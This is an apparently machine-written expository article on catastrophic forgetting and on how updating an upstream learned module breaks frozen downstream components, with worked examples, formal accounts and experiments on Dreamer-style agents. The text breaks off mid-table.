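# Catastrophic forgetting and the breakage of downstream components when a learned module is updated

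## How forgetting differs from the breakage of a downstream component

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities in a machine-learning model when it trains on something new. In a system with several learned parts, a downstream component can break even when no knowledge is lost. An update may leave one part's knowledge intact but change how its outputs represent that knowledge, and any other part that takes those outputs as input then performs worse. A method that prevents forgetting may therefore not prevent this breakage.

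### Modules, policies and updates

A module is a component that does one job inside a larger system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) models such a system as a graph of models that use one another's outputs. In a self-driving car, a pedestrian detector may use distances computed by a depth-estimation model. The depth model is the upstream module, and the detector is a downstream component. Anything that uses a module's outputs is downstream, whether it is a classifier, a safety monitor, a carefully worded prompt or a whole application. In an agent such as a robot or a game player, the downstream component is often the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The module upstream of a policy is commonly an encoder, a network that turns raw input, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a representation. Representation drift is any change in the numbers that the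 encoder produces for the same input, whether or not information is lost.

Training the whole chain together would give its parts a chance to adjust to one another, but engineers often can't do this. Wu and colleagues point out that a cloud provider may own one of the models, that some models are retrained every few hours and others rarely, and that a popular upstream module may have thousands of dependants. So at each update, a downstream component stays frozen (unchanged), is trained together with the module, or is retrained afterwards by its owners.

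Freezing also happens inside a single model. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) contrasts re-optimising all of a model's parameters for a new task with "frozen training", which fixes some of them and allocates only a small number to the new task. Similarly, an adapter, of which LoRA is the best-known kind, is a small set of added weights that engineers train while the main model's weights stay frozen. With the adapter switched on, the model can still respond differently to the same input, even though its original weights have not changed.

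### The discovery of forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the arithmetic experiment behind the 1989 finding. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. In the first trials, the network got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets.

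Researchers expected new learning to disturb old learning to some degree, since it does so in people. McCloskey and Cohen therefore used a network to repeat a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The people forgot the old pairs gradually. After an amount of new practice that left people about half right on the old pairs, the network got almost none right. Yet the network mastered both lists when it practised them together, so it could store both, and the loss came from learning them one after the other. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of how people recognise items they have studied.

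French attributes forgetting to the network's use of a single set of shared weights to store everything it has learned. Training on some patterns moves the weights to values that give correct outputs for those patterns. Training on others moves the weights again, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them suitable for the old patterns. Most remedies work on one step of this process. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training. Regularisation penalises changes in the weights or the outputs. An append-only design adds new parts without changing the old ones.

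A wrong answer on an old problem doesn't show that a network has lost the knowledge behind it. The 1989 test counted an answer as forgotten when the network's output missed the target by more than a set margin. In early work that French reviews, Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and relearning was often very quick. Those networks must have kept some of what they had learned, although later work found cases where much less survived.

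### A steering example

Suppose a vehicle has an encoder and a policy. The encoder turns each camera image into two numbers, (left, right), that measure how near an obstacle is on each side. The policy subtracts the right number from the left, then steers right if the result is positive and left otherwise. An obstacle on the left gives (0.9, 0.1), and the difference is 0.8, so the vehicle steers right and avoids the obstacle.

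Now an update swaps the encoder's two outputs, so the same image gives (0.1, 0.9). The difference is −0.8, and the frozen policy steers left, into the obstacle. When the obstacle is on the right, the policy steers right and hits it. The encoder has lost no information, because swapping the numbers back restores the old output. A policy trained on the new outputs learns to subtract in the opposite order and again makes no mistakes.

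An encoder retrained on night scenes might instead output (0.5, 0.5) for every daytime image. The policy then receives the same input whichever side the obstacle is on, so retraining the policy cannot help. If obstacles appear equally often on both sides, every possible policy is correct half the time on daytime images.

| Encoder | Output, obstacle on left | Output, obstacle on right | Frozen policy correct | Retrained policy correct |
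|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped outputs | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0% | 100% |
| Collapsed outputs | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 50% |

The frozen policy performs worse with the encoder that has forgotten nothing, so the size of the initial drop in performance does not reliably indicate its cause.

### The retraining test

What separates the two encoders is the last column of the table, and it suggests a general test: retrain the downstream component on the module's new outputs and see whether performance returns. Let A be the component's score with the old module, B its score with the updated module while it stays frozen, and C its score with the updated module after retraining. The breakage is A − B, and it splits into two parts:

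A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

Retraining the downstream component restores C − B, the part of the total drop A − B that is due only to the change of code. It does not restore the remainder, A − C. Retraining restores all of the swapped encoder's drop of 1 and none of the collapsed encoder's drop of 0.5.

Research on forgetting already uses this test inside single networks, where the last layer plays the role of the downstream component. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) fits a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to a network's features before and after the network learns another task. It counts only the drop in the probe's accuracy as forgetting by the representation. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) use the term "shallow forgetting" for a loss that a probe can recover and "deep forgetting"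 for a loss of the features themselves.

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, give a stark example. They trained an image classifier on ten tasks in a row, each with ten kinds of object, and took no measures against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. They then froze the whole network except its last layer, trained a new last layer on the first task's images, and got 0.415 back. In the terms above, 0.548 = 0.415 + 0.133: about three quarters of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the features and the layer that read them. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.630 as the accuracy originally learned on that task, which would bring the share down to about two thirds.)

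One can also translate the outputs back into the old code instead of retraining the component. For the swapped encoder, a linear map that exchanges the two numbers would do this. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from an image model's new features to its old ones and looked at which fine-grained visual features reappeared. The map recovered much of what had seemed deleted, though not all, and tended to recover less as the number of later tasks grew.

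A retrained component may score well because it learned the old task afresh from features that other tasks taught the module, rather than because the module remembered the task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, checked for this with a control. They trained one network on a sequence of 19 image tasks and another on the same sequence with a single task left out, then fitted new probes for that task to both. By the end of the sequence, the network that had trained on the task did hardly better than the one that hadn't, so the probe had recovered mostly general knowledge. Trivedi and Melwani may have seen the same effect, since probes on their network's earliest layers did slightly better on the first task after the nine later tasks than before them, and memory alone cannot produce a gain.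 The distinction hardly matters to someone who runs a system, because the module's outputs are good enough for the component if retraining restores it, but the control is necessary to support a claim that the module remembered the task.

A bad score after retraining can mislead too, since the fault may lie in the method of retraining. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, worked with agents that have a world model, a learned simulator of their surroundings, and a policy that had lost an old skill. With the world model held fixed, reinforcement learning in simulation failed to restore the skill in any of three runs. Imitation of the agent's own best simulated attempts restored it in all three. The information had been there throughout. (In these agents, output layers that co-trained with the world model kept up with its drift, while a policy that Nijjer froze lost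 almost everything.)

A module can also get better at its own task while the downstream component gets worse, even after retraining. Wu and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement. On the retraining test alone it looks like forgetting, because performance does not return. The two can be told apart by the module's score on its old task, which only forgetting lowers.

### Why the damage is silent

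Conventional software often fails visibly when a part changes. Compilers can trace which code depends on which, and a call to a missing function stops the program. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observe that tools for tracing dependencies on data are far less common. The swapped encoder still outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, so it passes a format check. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of any explicit specification of what a learned model does, which means an update can change the model's behavior without violating a contract.

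The module's own tests may not show anything wrong. The engineers who maintain the encoder will probably score it on how well it locates obstacles under its new convention, and by that measure it may have improved. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a systematic error in its input signal. When someone corrects the error, the signal becomes more accurate but the model immediately performs worse. They also warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, who can therefore hardly test an update against them.

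Averages can hide damage even when engineers measure the downstream task. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined the replacement of retrievers, the components that fetch passages for a language model to answer from. It compared BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, with three learned replacements on three document collections, using five settings for the number of passages. Every replacement increased the total number of queries served, but every one also broke some queries that BM25 had served. In a limited check of the language model's answers, some of the broken queries coincided with answers that went from right to wrong.

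### Measures

Retention is performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. Some papers report it as a plain score, such as Nijjer's average of an agent's results on the old task over the last three rounds of evaluation. Others report it as a ratio to the score before the later training. Trivedi and Melwani report that a probe kept 76% of its accuracy, which fell from 0.616 to 0.468.

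Backward transfer averages such changes over a whole sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a model on every task after each stage of training. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, and there are T tasks, then

backward transfer = the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over tasks i = 1 to T − 1

Positive backward transfer means that later training helped the earlier tasks, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. On 20 tasks that use handwritten digits at different rotations, an ordinary network trained with five passes over each task's data scored −0.40, an average loss of 40 percentage points per task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) notes that a method which holds back new learning can score well, because a model that never learned much has little to forget. Backward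 transfer is therefore of little use without the final accuracy. It also measures only the model that was trained, so it can stay at zero while a frozen component elsewhere in the system fails.

The more direct measure of breakage compares two versions case by case. It counts negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the number of cases that the old version got right.

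Suppose an old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and the new one loses 40 of those but gains 100 others. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The negative flip rate is 4% over all cases and 5% over the cases the old version got right. If the old version had been right on only 200 cases, the same 40 flips would give rates of 4% and 20%. The rate over all cases can never exceed the new version's error rate, which favors accurate models. For this reason, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides it by that error rate. In the first example, this shows that 40 of the new version's 140 mistakes, or about 29%, are ones the old version did not make. Dividing a rate over all cases by the old version's accuracy gives the rate over previously correct cases. If a paper omits that accuracy, readers cannot compare its figure with one that uses the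 other definition.

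## Mathematical accounts of both failures

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does a task, and training lowers it by changing the model's weights. The mathematics of forgetting involves one model with two losses, one for the old task and one for the new, while that of breakage involves two models, each with its own loss.

### Gradient interference

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. If g_new is the gradient on the new task and η is the learning rate, which scales the step, then each step changes the weights by −η g_new. The effect on the old task is roughly

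change in old loss = −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_new · H g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive if the gradients point in similar directions and negative if they conflict. H, the Hessian of the old loss, is a matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights move.

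Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss gradients are g_old = (1, 0) on the old task and g_new = (−0.6, 0.8) on the new task. Their dot product is −0.6, so a gradient step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old loss by −0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.06 to first order, while lowering the new task's loss by about 0.1.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines two examples as showing transfer if this dot product is positive and interference if negative. Both effects depend on shared weights. If two examples use entirely separate weights, their dot product is zero and neither can help or harm the other.

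One possible remedy based on the formula is to remove the part of each update that lies along the old gradient. In the example, this leaves (0, 0.8). The first-order rise in the old loss disappears, and the new loss falls by 0.064 instead of 0.1. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that this protects only tasks whose gradients the system has stored, and that the curvature term remains.

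*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper limit on forgetting. The more closely the gradients of old and new tasks align over the whole of training, the lower the limit. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a constant learning rate, another part of the limit grows with the number of steps, the number of tasks and the square of the learning rate.

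### Curvature at the old optimum

If training on the old task has finished, the weights are near a minimum of the old loss. The slopes are zero there, so g_old · g_new is zero for any new task, and only the curvature term is left.

Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 10 along the second weight and none along the first. The step above moves the second weight by 0.08 and raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.08² = 0.032. Ten such steps move it by 0.8 and raise the old loss by 3.2, a hundred times as much. By then, interference is no longer zero, because the old gradient is zero only at the minimum.

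Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, turn this into a limit on forgetting. If training on the second task moves the weights by Δw in total, then

forgetting ≈ ½ (Δw · H Δw) ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

where λ is the curvature in the old loss's sharpest direction and ‖Δw‖ is the distance moved. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad for long moves, as they acknowledge. The limit is also usually loose in large models, because a move in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the sharpest one.

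They tested the idea on two tasks using images of handwritten digits, with the pixels in a different order in each task. Some training settings, such as dropout (randomly switching off units), tend to lead to flatter minima. Forgetting was 1.61 on their scale with those settings on both tasks, and 19.37 without them. It was 4.77 with the settings on only the first task, and 12.45 with them on only the second. The shape of the minimum left by the old task therefore mattered more than how the new task was trained.

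The claim that only curvature matters depends on the old task being well learned. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the slope and curvature terms in small image classifiers. In three set-ups with 97–99% accuracy on the old task, the old task's leftover gradient was 2–7% as large as the new task's. In a fourth, with 78% accuracy, it was 94% as large when each task had its own outputs, and the slope term made up 57% of the damage 20 steps into the new task. In the well-trained networks, slope still made up 25–35% of the damage at that point. However, curvature was a good predictor of which runs would forget most, and slope added little to the prediction.

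Elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, builds its penalty from an estimate of this curvature for each weight. *PLATE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to adapters. If updates can move only in certain directions, the worst-case forgetting depends only on the curvature in those directions. A designer should therefore exclude the directions with high curvature, although finding them reliably is hard without the old data.

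### Sequences of linear regressions

A linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. For this model, researchers have proved how severe forgetting can become over a long sequence of tasks. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) assumes that infinitely many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly, and that at least one setting, w*, fits every task. The model trains on each task until its error on that task is zero, without access to the earlier tasks.

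Gradient descent then stops at the nearest setting that fits the current task. The settings that fit a task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through w*, and training moves the weights perpendicularly onto it:

w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*)

Here w_t is the model's weights after the t-th task and P_t is the projection for that task. Each projection brings the weights closer to w*, a perfect solution for all the tasks, or leaves the distance unchanged, but the model can still forget earlier tasks.

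Tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. With two weights, for example, the solutions to two tasks can be two lines that cross at w* at an angle θ. If the model starts on the first line at a distance of 1 from w*, training on the second task moves it to the nearest point on the second line. Its squared distance from the first line is then cos²θ × sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 45°, about 0.03 at 10° or 80°, and zero at 0° or 90°. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that a second task never causes forgetting, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the two tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°. Principal angles extend the idea of an angle to higher-dimensional spaces.

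Similar tasks disturb each other less at first, but repeated training takes longer to reconcile them. After ten rounds of both tasks, the squared distance is about one millionth at 45° but still 0.017 at 10°.

If the tasks can come in any order and each comes only once, forgetting can be almost total, even though one setting of the weights, w*, would do every task perfectly. Evron and colleagues scale the problem so that forgetting is at most 1, and construct sequences whose forgetting approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows. Each task is similar to the one before, so the weights make little progress towards w*. Most of the tasks are also close to the first one and nearly perpendicular to the last, so fitting the last task undoes the fit to them.

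Forgetting fades when the same tasks recur, whether in a fixed cycle or in random order. The first upper bound on forgetting in random order grew with the number of weights, which made it useless for very large models. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) removed that dependence, but its bound shrinks only as 1/k^(1/4), where k is the number of tasks seen. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proves that the expected loss on the tasks seen so far, defined as half the squared error, is at most 10R²‖w*‖²/k, where R measures the scale of the data. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, then after 1,000 tasks the 2025 bound is above 1, which is too large to be informative, while the 2026 bound is 0.01.

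Choosing the task order deliberately can be riskier than choosing it at random. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied the rule of always training next on the task that moves the weights furthest. This rule beat random order in their experiments, but they also constructed collections of tasks on which a single pass in this order causes catastrophic forgetting, however many tasks there are.

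All these results assume that a common solution exists, and they measure error on the training data. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection picture to a class of deep networks trained with a very weak penalty on changes to the weights. The limits above do not automatically apply to these networks, because they require each task's set of solutions to be convex (free of dents and holes), and the solution sets of deep networks usually are not.

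### The rotation argument

The results so far all concern the loss of the model being trained. Now suppose that this model is a module whose internal representation is also the input to a downstream component, called an outside reader. The module turns each input into a vector z, and its last layer, or head, multiplies z by a matrix W to produce the module's output, Wz. The outside reader is frozen and computes Vz from the same vector, where V is a fixed matrix.

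Let an update rotate every representation, so that the module produces Rz instead of z, and let it rotate the head the opposite way, from W to WRᵀ. The module's answer is then

WRᵀRz = Wz

because Rᵀ undoes R. The answer is the same for every input, so the module's loss is the same on every task, old or new. But the outside reader now computes VRz.

For example, if z = (3, 1) and the head has weights (2, 1), the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A quarter turn changes z to (−1, 3) and the head's weights to (−1, 2), so the output is still 7. But the output of a reader that returns the first number of z changes from 3 to −1. A half turn would reverse the sign of every number in z, so an unchanged linear classifier that decides by the sign of a weighted sum would go from always right to always wrong.

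Therefore, no method can guarantee the performance of downstream components by protecting only the module's own loss. The loss is constant along the rotation, so at a minimum of the loss, the curvature in the rotation's direction is zero, and the measures used for forgetting would rate that direction as perfectly safe. A penalty on changes to individual weights may happen to discourage the rotation, but a penalty based on the exact curvature would not.

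*QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, rotates the vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks and adjusts the weights to cancel the effect. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way gives the same outputs as the original on every input. A test of the outputs would therefore not detect the change, but a monitor that reads the internal vectors would receive different numbers.

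Other results describe how much models' internal representations can differ when their outputs are the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that compute probabilities from the dot products of an input's vector with a vector for each possible answer, as most language models and classifiers do. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that, under some conditions, representations in layers further from the output can differ only by an approximately rigid transformation, such as a rotation.

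Engineers could repair a linear change by estimating the map and undoing it. But the guarantee of a linear map requires identical outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical outputs are not enough. In their construction, each answer has a vector and a cluster of inputs around it, and the second model shuffles the positions of the clusters along with their answers. As the answer vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the gap between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. The clusters stay in different arrangements, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. The researchers also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well.

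Under a proposed stricter measure of the distance between two models' outputs, closeness does imply similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) develops a bound based on logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. None of these theorems predicts how much an ordinary update will change a module's representations, which may stay close to the old ones because the updated module starts from its old weights.

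### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining completely repairs the damage from a rotation if the reader is linear, because the reader can learn VRᵀ. Self-defeating improvements cause damage that remains after retraining. Wu and colleagues define them on their graph of models, in which each model's loss is measured on its own fixed test set. An engineer replaces a model v with v′ and then retrains every model downstream of it with the same learning algorithm. The update is a self-defeating improvement if the loss of v′ is no higher than that of v, but at least one retrained downstream model has a higher loss than before.

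To explain how this can happen, they split a downstream model's excess error, meaning its error above the lowest that any system could achieve, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is the error that even the best possible downstream model would make because it must work from the module's outputs. The approximation error is the additional error from restricting the downstream model to a certain type, such as linear classifiers. The estimation error is the additional error from training on limited data with an imperfect algorithm.

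Here is an invented example with a linear downstream classifier:

| | Old module | Updated module |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error any system could achieve | 2% | 2% |
| Lowest error from the module's outputs | 5% | 4% |
| Lowest error for a linear classifier on those outputs | 8% | 11% |
| Error of the trained classifier | 10% | 12% |
| Upstream error | 3 | 2 |
| Approximation error | 3 | 7 |
| Estimation error | 2 | 1 |

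The updated module's outputs contain more useful information, but a linear classifier cannot extract it, so the system gets worse. With a more flexible classifier, the same update might improve the system.

Any of the three parts can grow. The upstream error grows if the module's measure of success leaves out something the downstream task depends on. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs the same representation, which ruins a downstream classifier of dog breeds. The approximation error grows in their drawing of a module that places points on a plane, because a straight line no longer separates the two classes even though the new positions are more accurate. The estimation error grows if the new outputs require a more complicated boundary than the downstream model can learn from its data, which in their illustration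 is only six examples.

When a downstream model depends on two upstream modules, u and v, Wu and colleagues split the upstream error again. One part, the compatibility error, is the extra error from using v instead of the module that would best complement u. An update to u can increase this error even if v does not change, because a different module may best complement the new u.

Cancelling errors are the clearest case of an improved module making a system less accurate. Suppose two modules estimate the same distance. The first has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the second always errs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so their average is exactly right. An update then halves the standard deviation of the first module's errors to 1 metre but makes those errors independent of the second module's. Retraining the downstream model cannot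 recover the lost accuracy, because the best it can do is give the first estimate four times the weight of the second, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two classifiers. In their second case, an improved module starts to make exactly the same predictions as the other, so the downstream model loses the extra information it got from having both.

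### The stereo-vision test

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that uses a pair of cameras to detect cars and pedestrians. The upstream module estimates disparity, the shift in a point's position between the left and right images. A fixed formula converts disparity to depth, and two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, look for objects in the resulting 3D point cloud. They trained the old module to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error on the test images fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors and scored them by average precision, where higher is better.

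| Detector (3D boxes) | Old module | New module |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, although the same detector's score for locating pedestrians on a top-down map fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

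Wu and colleagues attribute the failure for cars to upstream error. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. With a constant of 400, a disparity that is too small by 1 moves an object from 10 metres to about 10.3, but moves one at 50 metres to about 57. The new module was more accurate within 20 metres, with a disparity error of 1.21 compared with the old module's 1.32, but less accurate beyond that, at about 1.2 compared with 1.1. Most cars in the images are far away, so the update was hardly an improvement for the car detector, although the average disparity error did not show this.

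The same explanation cannot work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new module was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier points from distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new module and 30.53 with the old one, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 with the new module and 44.10 with the old one.

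So the new module's outputs contained better information about nearby pedestrians, and performance originally fell because the detectors failed to use it. Of the three errors, this was an approximation or estimation error, though the experiment does not show which. The experiment also shows that a fall in performance after retraining may be due more to the downstream model's training data than to the module. The remedy only partly worked for Point-RCNN, whose score of 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 it had scored with the old module and the full training data. Wu and colleagues give single scores with no range across repeated runs, so the drop of about 7 points for pedestrians is stronger evidence than the drops of about 1 point for cars.

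### The earlier engineering account

Sculley and colleagues described much of this in 2015, without a formal model. They call the general problem entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input to a model changes, the best weights for all its other inputs may change too, so engineers cannot improve one part in isolation.

They anticipated the compatibility error in their account of ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Ensembles often work well because their members make unrelated mistakes. Improving one member can make the whole ensemble less accurate if that member's remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the others.

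They also describe correction cascades. A team that needs a slightly different version of an existing model may train a small second model to correct the first one's output, and another team may then correct the correction. Each layer depends on the errors of the one below. This can cause an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate harms the system. They recommend training the original model to handle the different cases, or building a separate model.

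The later theory does not address undeclared consumers. Wu and colleagues' definition covers every model downstream in the graph, so applying it requires a complete graph, but undeclared consumers are missing from the graph. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements, because engineers under deadline pressure will otherwise use whatever signal is most convenient.

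## Experiments on agents whose world model and policy are updated separately

Some agents consist of a world model and a policy that are trained at different times and on different objectives. An experimenter can freeze one while the other keeps learning, to look for the cause when the agent loses an old skill. The world model may have forgotten the old task, its encoding may have drifted from the one the policy learned to use, or the policy may have forgotten what to do.

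### How a Dreamer agent learns

Most of these experiments use agents of the Dreamer family. Their world model has an encoder, which outputs a compact code, and a dynamics model. The dynamics model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It predicts the next code from this memory, the current code and the agent's action. Output layers called heads predict the reward, reconstruct the image and, in some versions, estimate whether the episode will continue. The policy, which this literature calls the actor, receives the code and the memory instead of the image.

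Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training cycle with three steps:

1. The world model trains on episodes from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience.
2. The world model's weights stay fixed while the actor practises on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded observation. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for a set number of steps. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of actions that led to high predicted rewards. A critic, a network that estimates the rewards still to come, helps to judge the actions.
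3. The actor plays in the real environment, and the agent adds the new episodes to the buffer.

The world model is the upstream module and the actor is the downstream component. Updating the world model may change the code, and updating the actor then gives it a chance to adjust.

### The assumption about the world model

Researchers who train Dreamer agents on several tasks in a row have mostly tried to prevent forgetting in the world model and expected the actor to benefit. Kessler and colleagues built Continual-Dreamer, an agent that keeps its replay buffer from task to task, and argue that training inside the world model "ensures that the policy generalizes to previously seen environments".

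Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesize that a world model that stays accurate across tasks will help preserve performance on the old ones. Half of the replay buffer in their agent, WMAR, holds recent experience, and the other half holds a random sample of all experience so far. They consider changes in the latent code harmless because imagined rollouts are so easy to generate that the actor can train on them until it has adapted, but they concede that drift could matter if the actor is frozen. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) extended WMAR in *ARROW* and found that the resulting agent lost much less of its old skills than an ordinary Dreamer agent. They took this as a sign that the world model had stayed accurate.

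*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses generated examples of old experience and a frozen copy of the old world model to protect the world model from forgetting. *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) generates its replay data from saved copies of both the old world model and the old policy.

Scores on old tasks cannot be used to test the assumption, because a failure in either the world model or the actor could cause a low score. Nijjer therefore examined the components separately.

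### Freezing one component

Nijjer's agents learned tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes. The world model had 17 million weights and the actor 1.8 million. The full sequence had four tasks: opening a locked door with a key (DoorKey), finding the gap in a wall (SimpleCrossing), finding the gap in a strip of lava (LavaGap) and passing through two rooms (MultiRoom). Scores run from 0 to 1, and Nijjer counted a task as retained if the agent's average score on it over the last three evaluations was at least 0.6. Most experiments used three runs with different random seeds.

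The first experiments used two tasks and no replay. When the world model and the actor both kept training, the score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 in the three runs. Nijjer then froze the actor once it had mastered the first task and kept training only the world model. Retention was 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07, so freezing the actor did not improve retention.

A frozen actor cannot forget, so this fall in the score is downstream breakage. Nijjer describes the world model's loss of the old representation without replay as total, but the evidence is the fall in the score, and the swapped encoder in the steering example would produce the same fall without losing any information. Nijjer did not train a new actor for the old task on the updated world model, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall came from lost knowledge and how much from a change in how the world model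 encodes information.

Nijjer also tried the opposite, freezing the world model after the first task, and the agent never learned the second task. The actor trains only on experience simulated by the world model, and the frozen model could simulate only the first task. Nijjer stopped the test early after a single run because the outcome seemed certain.

### What replay preserved

Next, the agents learned all four tasks with a buffer that kept every episode. Scores stayed at about 0.96 on DoorKey, 0.94 on LavaGap and 0.8 on MultiRoom, but the SimpleCrossing score fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs.

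Nijjer tested whether the world model had forgotten SimpleCrossing by comparing the rewards it predicted at moments of success with those it predicted at moments without reward. The gap at the end of training was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the gap just after the agent learned the task. Nijjer had preregistered the opposite prediction, that the reward head would forget some tasks. The reward head also worked on the deteriorated actor's episodes, where the gap was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on selected good episodes, and it predicted no reward for failures. Predictions of when an episode ends stayed accurate, and the critic's estimates for old tasks rose slightly.

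The latent code had drifted. Nijjer re-encoded old images with the current encoder and measured the margin in favor of the old task's actions. It was −0.25 at the end of the run, compared with +4.5 and +2.7 for more stable tasks. The reward head and the critic had adapted to the drift because they trained alongside the encoder. The actor lost the skill even though it had also trained alongside the encoder and its rollouts could start from old episodes.

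These probes covered rewards, values and episode endings. They did not directly measure whether the world model still predicted the effects of actions correctly, which an actor needs to train on imagined trajectories.

### Relearning inside a frozen world model

The recovery test fills part of that gap. Nijjer froze the final world model of each run and retrained only the actor, using rollouts that started from stored SimpleCrossing episodes. During retraining, the agent acted in the real environment only for evaluation. One version used Dreamer's standard reinforcement learning. The other used self-imitation, in which the reward head and critic scored the actor's rollouts and the actor learned to copy its own actions from the top-scoring quarter.

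| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reached 0.84, then fell to 0.38 | collapsed to 0.0 | never passed 0.57 | 0 of 3 |
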